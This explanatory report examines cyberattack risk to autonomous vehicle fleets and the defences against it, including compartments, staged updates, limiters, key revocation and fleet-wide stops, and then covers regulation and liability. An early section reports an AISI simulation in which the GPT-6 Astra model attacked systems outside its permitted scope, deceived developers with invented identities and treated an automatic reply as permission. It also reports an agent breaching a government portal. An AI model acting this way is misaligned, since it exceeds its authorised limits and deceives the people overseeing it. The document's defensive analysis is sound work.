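Criminals are already using AI in attacks without waiting for the most capable models. ARTEX mostly combines existing techniques and can use several companies' models. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, which covers an FBI alert of 13 November 2026, reports that in some cases ARTEX users went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a compromised backup service. Investigators identified at least 162 that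 the attackers had compromised.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

An AI agent can also attack without the usual human motives. In September 2026 AISI reported a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra was supposed to test the security of a limited set of systems. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that set, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the model inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

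AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour, and no real systems were at risk. The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The coverage gives percentages without the number of runs, so the precision of the comparison is hard to judge.

When Astra asked for permission, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that reply as approval. AISI then made the limits of the test clearer, but Astra still occasionally attacked systems outside those limits.

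Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-statistics portal and opened non-public files. An outside agent might likewise break into a fleet company's systems while pursuing an unrelated task. Fear of punishment and lack of profit help explain why people hold back, but they may not restrain an agent at all.

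### Defenders can use the same models

A defender can run the same kind of search on its own systems and repair what it finds. When AISI did this with its own cloud service, one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

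The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with AI models. It then published 26 catalogue entries covering 75 flaws, compared with fewer than five entries in a typical month, according to CyberScoop. Measuring how much safer the products became would require a count of the flaws that remain.

Some searches for software flaws help both attackers and defenders. During a test of its ability to write attacks, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI said it was reporting them to V8's developers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the standard models were refusing many legitimate security requests.

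Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects models as capable as Astra to become openly available during 2027. He cites AISI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, because users can run open models without the developer's monitoring.

SharkNinja took 141 days to patch its servers, which would use up most or all of that time. A robotaxi company can update its cars in a day, but it first has to find the flaw and test the fix. Companies that do this well may become safer while slower ones fall behind. The NCSC expects this kind of divide by 2027, with a large proportion of systems becoming more vulnerable.

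### Can anyone put a number on it?

Haigh's assessment is the most relevant official one here, but it concerns office networks. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. He didn't give a percentage, and he cautioned that the Zero Energy test doesn't show that a model could get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Musk's warning didn't include a probability either.

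Experts' forecasts in this field also deserve some caution. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which took five months to build, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Multiplying guesses doesn't produce a useful estimate of how likely a fleet takeover is. A takeover requires somebody to try, get into the platform and then gain control of the vehicles. If the chance of each step, given the one before, is between 10 and 50 per cent, the combined chance is between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent a year, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a sensible price.

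It is easier to rank attacks on a fleet by likelihood than to estimate the probability of each. An attack on a fleet company's office computers or customer data is much more likely than a deliberate stoppage of its vehicles, because criminals already make money from attacks of the first kind. A stoppage is more likely than a mass hijacking of moving cars. A war could make stoppages much more likely within days, but mass hijackings would still be technically difficult.

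## How can a company keep one breach from taking the whole fleet?

A company can limit how many machines an attacker reaches, how much harm each machine can do and how long recovery takes. It can divide the fleet into isolated groups, release updates in stages, build in limits that the AI model can't override, watch for abuse, revoke stolen keys and send crews to recover the machines. Each measure costs money or slows operations, and none works against every kind of attack.

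Outsiders mostly can't tell which of these measures a fleet has. None of the seven companies in the set of letters that opens with Interiano described staged releases or a plan for withdrawing stolen keys, though Senator Markey hadn't asked about either.

### Compartments

If a company divides 4,500 vehicles into ten compartments of 450, each with its own servers and keys, an intruder who takes over one command server can give orders to only 450 vehicles and has to break in again to reach any others. In the Manhattan simulation, splitting the cars among 20 separate networks kept the chance of cutting the city into disconnected parts below 10 per cent.

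Separate servers give little protection if one administrator's password opens all of them. Zoox told Markey that its cars communicate over a private, isolated wireless network, and Motional told him that it segments its communications. These are sensible precautions against outsiders, but neither company said it had separated its cars from one another.

Compartments also conflict with having centres back each other up. If one of Waymo's assistance centres fails, Waymo's system automatically reassigns the work to another. That is useful in a power cut, but it means each centre must be able to help cars that another centre normally serves.

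Separate teams also need more staff. In an invented example, requests keep 50 assistants busy on average. If requests arrive independently, the number of busy assistants has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. To cover two standard deviations above the average, one shared team needs 50 + 2 × √50, or about 64 assistants. Ten separate teams that average five busy assistants each need 5 + 2 × √5, or about 9.5 assistants per team and 95 in total. A company that can't afford this could share its assistants and separate only its update servers and signing keys, which matter more because assistants can usually only give advice.

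A backdoor in the AI model affects every compartment, since they all run the same model. Giving each compartment its own model would help, but the company would have to train and test ten models.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the company sends an update to a small share of the fleet and waits before sending it to more. The table follows one update through a fleet of 4,500 vehicles, with two days at each stage. The rare fault in the fourth column disables one updated vehicle in 1,000 per day. (The waiting time and fault rate are invented.)

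| Stage | Vehicles updated | Fault visible at once | Chance that a rare fault appears during the stage | Change dormant until a set date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | Company stops the release | 9% | Nothing to see |
| 10% | 450 | Not reached | 59% | Nothing to see |
| 100% | 4,500 | Not reached | Over 99.9% | Affects all 4,500 on the date |

A fault that shows up immediately therefore reaches 45 vehicles instead of 4,500. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, crashed computers within minutes.

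The chance that at least one vehicle shows the rare fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵈ, where *p* is the daily chance per vehicle, *n* is the number of vehicles and *d* is the number of days. Reaching a 99 per cent chance takes about 4,600 vehicle-days, which is 102 days with 45 vehicles but only about ten with 450. A company would therefore do better to lengthen the 10 per cent stage than the 1 per cent stage.

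An attacker who knows the schedule can wait for it to end. The malicious code in SolarWinds' software stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, which would have outlasted every stage in the table. To trigger such code early, a company can run test vehicles with their clocks set months ahead, but code that checks the time against satellite signals might detect the false date. The company can also keep a tenth of the fleet on the previous version for a month, which would protect 450 vehicles from a malicious change timed to take effect that month but would also delay any security fixes in the update.

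Staging also delays good repairs. When Waymo changed its maps and weather limits after the flood incident in April 2026, the changes reached the whole fleet that day. Under the table's schedule, 90 per cent of the vehicles would have waited four days. The company could exempt changes that only restrict what vehicles do, such as closing a road to them. But an attacker who gained control of the channel for these exempt changes could stop the fleet by closing every road.

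An intruder who controls the release system can also skip the stages. To prevent this, each vehicle can have its own fixed waiting time and refuse to install an update until that much time has passed since the release date. The date has to come from a signer outside the release system, or the intruder could backdate it.

### Limits the AI model can't override

A driving model is too complicated for anyone to check completely. A company can put a much simpler program between the model and the brakes, on a separate computer with its own sensor. The program needs to know only the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object in its path. It brakes if that distance falls below

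*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the braking rate. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², *d* is about 11 metres at 25 mph and 26 metres at 40 mph. The same computer can enforce a top speed.

This limits the harm from a backdoored model, bad advice or false driving software, as long as the attacker can't change the limiter too. The limiter is safest if it accepts updates only through a cable. But if a technician needed half an hour per vehicle, correcting it in 4,500 vehicles would take 2,250 hours, or about 14 working days for 20 technicians. Nuro told Markey that it uses multiple independent layers of protection, but neither Nuro nor Waymo disclosed whether its backup systems accept updates from the same source as the main system.

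A safety check can also cause accidents. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a 2021 crash of a test car owned by the robotaxi company Pony.ai. A diagnostic program wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A limiter that brakes too readily makes rear-end collisions more likely, and these made up 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022. A limiter also can't stop an attacker from halting cars or sending them to the wrong place.

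Robots and software agents need different limits. A robot arm can have a force limit and an emergency button wired directly to its motors. The button shouldn't depend on the operator's app, because flaws like those in the Vision 60 could let an intruder lock the operator out of the app. For an agent, an ordinary program outside the model can refuse to delete more than, say, 20 files without the user's confirmation. Because that program only counts files, an instruction hidden in an email can't change what it does, even if the instruction changes what the model does.

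### Detecting abuse early

May Mobility told Markey that a dedicated operations centre continuously monitors the communications between its vehicles and servers. Such monitoring can catch someone using a stolen account from an unfamiliar place, or a sudden rise in stop orders.

The number of vehicles an attacker reaches depends on how fast the platform sends orders and how soon someone notices the attack. If the platform can send 4,500 stop orders at once, a warning ten minutes later comes too late to protect any of the vehicles. If it can send at most 20 a minute, the attacker will have reached 200 vehicles after ten minutes and would need 3 hours and 45 minutes to reach all 4,500. The same limit would also slow the company's own orders in a real emergency stop.

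A company can also check what software its vehicles are running. When a vehicle starts, its hardware root of trust can hash the installed software and sign the hash, so that a separate server can compare it with the approved version's hash. This detects unapproved software that an intruder installed, but not a corrupted update that the company signed, because the company's records list that version as approved.

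Published risk scores can mislead a company deciding which threats to watch for. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scored 42 threats by averaging five ratings. Malicious code in a wireless update received 3.4, while misleading images received 3.8. The update even rated lower for the number of users affected. That might be reasonable for one car, but in a fleet a malicious update can reach every vehicle, while a misleading sign affects only those that pass it.

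They also suggest that a vehicle under attack could slow down gradually or hand control to a prepared human. A robotaxi has no such human on board, so detecting an attack helps only if the car or the company can respond effectively.

### Withdrawing stolen keys

If each vehicle has its own key, the company can withdraw a stolen one fairly easily, because its servers can reject one vehicle without affecting the others. If all the vehicles share a key, the company has to replace it in every vehicle, and the thief can use the stolen key until the last vehicle has the replacement.

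The company can prepare for the theft of its signing key by putting a second public key in every vehicle and keeping the matching private key offline. If the first private key is stolen, the company uses the second to sign an order that cancels the first. A vehicle that the attacker has already altered may ignore the order, and one in an underground garage won't receive the order until it comes out.

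Keys for the command channel can also expire automatically. If each one lasts 24 hours, a thief who can't renew it loses access within a day, even if the company never notices the theft. But if the server that renews the keys fails, the whole fleet could be cut off within a day. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software similarly cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2. Longer-lasting keys give the company more time to repair its server, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen key.

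### Getting the vehicles back

If software can't restore a vehicle, somebody has to go to it. Motional told Markey that it may send nearby field staff when it can't resolve a problem remotely. Tesla said it has slow remote driving partly to avoid waiting for staff to arrive. But an attacker could use the same tool, and the company might have to switch it off after a breach.

Compartments make recovery much faster. If 20 crews each clear two vehicles an hour (invented figures), they need about 11 hours for a compartment of 450 vehicles but nearly five days of continuous work for a whole fleet of 4,500. A company could also borrow crews from unaffected cities if the breach stayed in one compartment, but not if it reached the whole fleet, because every city would need its own.

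Crews also need clean software that the compromised platform can't alter. A copy in permanent memory on each vehicle would work, but it goes out of date and conflicts with the rule that vehicles should refuse older versions. The company can resolve that conflict by signing the old software again under a higher version number, provided its signing keys are still safe. Until the company knows how the attacker got in, restored vehicles may be compromised again as soon as they reconnect.

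### How should a car stop?

A robotaxi that loses its connection can stop in its lane, pull over or finish the trip.

| Response | Advantage | Drawback | What an attacker gains by cutting the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Needs the least from the car | Blocks traffic and may strand passengers | A road blockage |
| Pull over | Usually clears the lane | Needs working sensors and free space | A service shutdown and some blockages |
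| Finish the trip | Passengers arrive | Company can't warn or stop the car | A service that gradually runs down |

The operators' letters mostly describe vehicles pulling over. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Aurora's trucks can leave the freeway if an assistant doesn't respond. Motional's cars make a controlled stop suited to the road, and Nuro's come to what the company calls a safe state, which could mean any kind of stop. Zoox said its car can operate fully without a connection to its assistants, but didn't say whether the car would finish a trip.

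Cars can't always pull over. If 450 cars lose their connection in a busy city and, say, 90 per cent find a space, 45 still block a lane. That is far better than all 450 stopping where they are, as the cars in Wuhan reportedly did.

Moving can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later changed its software so that its cars would stay stopped after similar collisions.

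The car's response should therefore depend on what has failed. Losing its connection doesn't impair a car's sensors or brakes, so it can usually finish its trip and take no new ones. A car with failing sensors may have to stop at once. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's driverless-car rules, allows for this difference. Companies must describe how a car will move a safe distance from active lanes after a dangerous failure, but the car has to do this only "to the extent practicable".

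If cars finish their trips after losing their connection, an attacker who has altered the driving software can jam the connection to prevent the company from ordering them to stop. The company could make each car pull over unless it receives a signed all-clear every ten minutes, but then anyone who jams the signal for ten minutes can halt every car in the area.

### Should anyone be able to stop the whole fleet?

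A fleet-wide emergency stop could save many lives if an attacker were steering the cars, but whoever captured it could halt every car.

When a company suspects an attack, it should stop the fleet if

*p* × *H* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that somebody hostile is steering the cars, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent and *S* is the harm of stopping. Put another way, it should stop when *p* is greater than *S*/*H*.

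Suppose stopping every car in its lane does 1 unit of harm, and letting a steering attack continue does 50. (All figures here are invented.) The company should stop the fleet if *p* is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the cars can pull over instead, doing only 0.2 units of harm, the threshold drops to 0.4 per cent.

An alarm makes an attack more likely, but often not by enough. Suppose the chance of a steering attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. An alarm detects 95 per cent of attacks and goes off wrongly on one day in 1,000. When it sounds, the chance of a real attack is

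0.00001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9 per cent

That is enough to justify making the cars pull over, but not stopping them in their lanes. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality sounds, the chance rises to about 90 per cent and either kind of stop is justified. Two alarms that rely on the same server are not independent.

The stop order also has to work on compromised cars. If altered software blocks it half the time, stopping prevents only half the harm and both thresholds double. The order should therefore go to the separate limiter rather than the main driving software.

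An emergency stop is worth building only if it would prevent more harm than attackers are likely to cause by capturing it. Suppose a steering attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year and the stop would prevent 80 per cent of its 50 units of harm. The stop then prevents an expected 0.001 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.04 units of harm a year. If an attacker has a 1-in-50 chance per year of capturing the stop and would do 1 unit of harm with it, it adds an expected 0.02 units a year, so it is worth having on these figures. But an attacker would probably strike at rush hour, and if that tripled the harm, the stop would add 0.06 units a year and do more harm than good. Making the cars pull over could cut that added harm to a fifth, so a company should make sure they can do this before it builds a fleet-wide stop.

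Several people or systems could hold the authority to use it.

| Who decides | Likely speed | Evidence available | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff on duty | Minutes | Platform logs and reports from cars | An insider or intruder uses their accounts |
| Company executive | Minutes to hours | What staff report | Reluctance to halt the business |
| Police or fire service | Minutes | What crews see on the street | A false or mistaken request |
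| Regulator | Hours to days | Mostly what the company provides | Acts too late |
| The cars themselves | Seconds | Their own sensors and messages | A shared fault stops them all |

The most sensible arrangement is probably to let staff on duty stop one compartment immediately, but require approval from someone outside the company to stop the rest. That person would have to be available day and night and understand the evidence. If approval takes ten minutes, the attack continues in the other compartments for ten minutes, but a dishonest employee can't halt the entire fleet alone.

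California already requires parts of such a system. According to the California State Assembly, remote staff must be able to immobilise each vehicle individually, but the law doesn't require a single order that stops them all. Emergency officials can also declare an "avoidance area". The California DMV explains that the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the officials specify. State law gives the company two minutes to pass on the order. Officials could have used this power in San Francisco's blackout. However, a forged order covering a whole city might clear the city of robotaxis, so companies need a reliable way to verify who sent an order.

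### What do the rules require?

Two United Nations regulations set the main international rules for vehicle cybersecurity. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a *cybersecurity management system*, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The regulation covers threats from suppliers, the carmaker's servers and staff who abuse their access. The carmaker must monitor its vehicles for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority's certificate for the management system lasts at most three years.

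Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering and keep records of which software their vehicles have. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. That would help with a fault like CrowdStrike's, but not with a malicious update that installs successfully.

The European Union has applied both regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States has not adopted them. Neither regulation requires compartments or staged releases, so a company can comply and still send one update to every car at once.

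The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that contain software or connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents, as well as flaws that attackers are already exploiting. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
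- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies have to fill in the form by hand because their systems can't yet submit reports automatically. This is a small burden for one incident but could take up staff time during an attack on several products.

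An attacker's takeover of the security update channel counts as a severe incident, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. But a company doesn't have to report a flaw if there is no evidence of malicious use. SharkNinja apparently wouldn't have had to report the flaw in its vacuums, because the researcher had demonstrated it on machines he owned. The rule keeps the number of reports manageable, but regulators may learn of a fleet-wide flaw only after somebody exploits it.

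The act's other requirements, such as security by design and at least five years of support for most products, apply from 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the act exempts motor vehicles, aviation products and defence equipment. Robotaxis are therefore mostly subject to the UN regulations. The act generally covers home robots, as well as the cloud servers that control them if the manufacturer is responsible for those servers and the robot needs them for one of its functions.

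The act covers only some software agents. It applies to a coding assistant that a programmer installs, if the company supplies it commercially, but not to an agent that customers use only through a web browser. Yet the browser agent may hold just as many access tokens, and its provider keeps all of them in one place. Cloud providers have separate security duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, but the EU adopted the directive in 2022, before such agents were common.

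California has the most detailed recent rules for driverless cars in the United States. The state approved them on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to offer a public service must submit a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that its vehicles are safe. The safety case must cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. The company must also certify that its vehicles meet applicable industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. Its vehicle-monitoring system must include a backup communications network, and the company must describe what happens if the connection fails.

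These requirements are useful, but the cybersecurity certification doesn't name a standard, and the company certifies itself. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can consult outside experts about the safety case. Inside Global Tech points out that the DMV must find that a service poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The DMV could therefore insist on compartments or staged releases, but companies can't tell in advance whether it will.

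The new enforcement powers may matter more. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, cover a smaller area or operate for shorter hours. These limits would also reduce the number of cars an attacker could reach.

Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in an active lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must state whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time. Over several years, these reports could provide much better evidence on common-cause failures than news coverage does.

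The same rules lift California's ban on driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), though the trucks may not carry hazardous materials or bulk liquids. At the same speed, an 80,000-pound truck has 16 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound robotaxi, which strengthens the case for limits that the driving model can't override.

### Who is liable after a hack?

The attacker is liable in principle, but victims may never find the attacker, or may find one who can't pay, so they are more likely to sue the companies involved. *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a study from the research organisation RAND, concluded that existing US law could handle most claims from small and medium attacks. Carmakers, software suppliers, distributors and fleet operators could all be liable, as could an owner who refused an important security update or a public agency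 whose negligence created the opportunity for the attack.

Much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the attack. A company that ignored a weakness attackers had already exploited elsewhere would be in a poor position, so every published case makes it harder for other fleet companies to claim they couldn't have known.

Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, a US judge expressed this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose compartments cost $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. They prevent an expected loss of 0.009 × $1 billion, or $9 million a year, so a court could reasonably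 call it negligent not to have them. In a real case, the two sides would mostly argue about the probabilities, because nobody knows them well.

Jeep owners sued Fiat Chrysler after Miller and Valasek demonstrated a hack of a Jeep. Nobody had hacked the owners' own cars, but they argued that they had paid too much for vehicles with a security flaw. In 2022 a US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the owners hadn't supported that claim with evidence. A flaw that nobody has exploited may therefore cost a company little in court.

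Delta Air Lines has had more success against CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, which Delta says cost it about $500 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let its gross negligence claim go ahead. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tried the update on a single computer first. The judge didn't decide who was right, but the ruling suggests that a fleet company could face a similar claim if it skipped a staged release.

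European law has become clearer and more favourable to victims. A directive that the EU adopted in 2024, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. A contribution to the harm by a third party, such as a hacker, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a successful hack alone may not prove that. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not a business's lost income, so a shop that lost sales because stopped robotaxis blocked its entrance would need another basis for a claim.

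None of this helps much if the losses exceed what the company and its insurers can pay. Winkelman and colleagues warned that a large attack could bankrupt companies and leave victims without compensation, and suggested that governments consider backing insurers, as the United States did for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks. A wartime shutdown of several fleets could easily fall under that exclusion.
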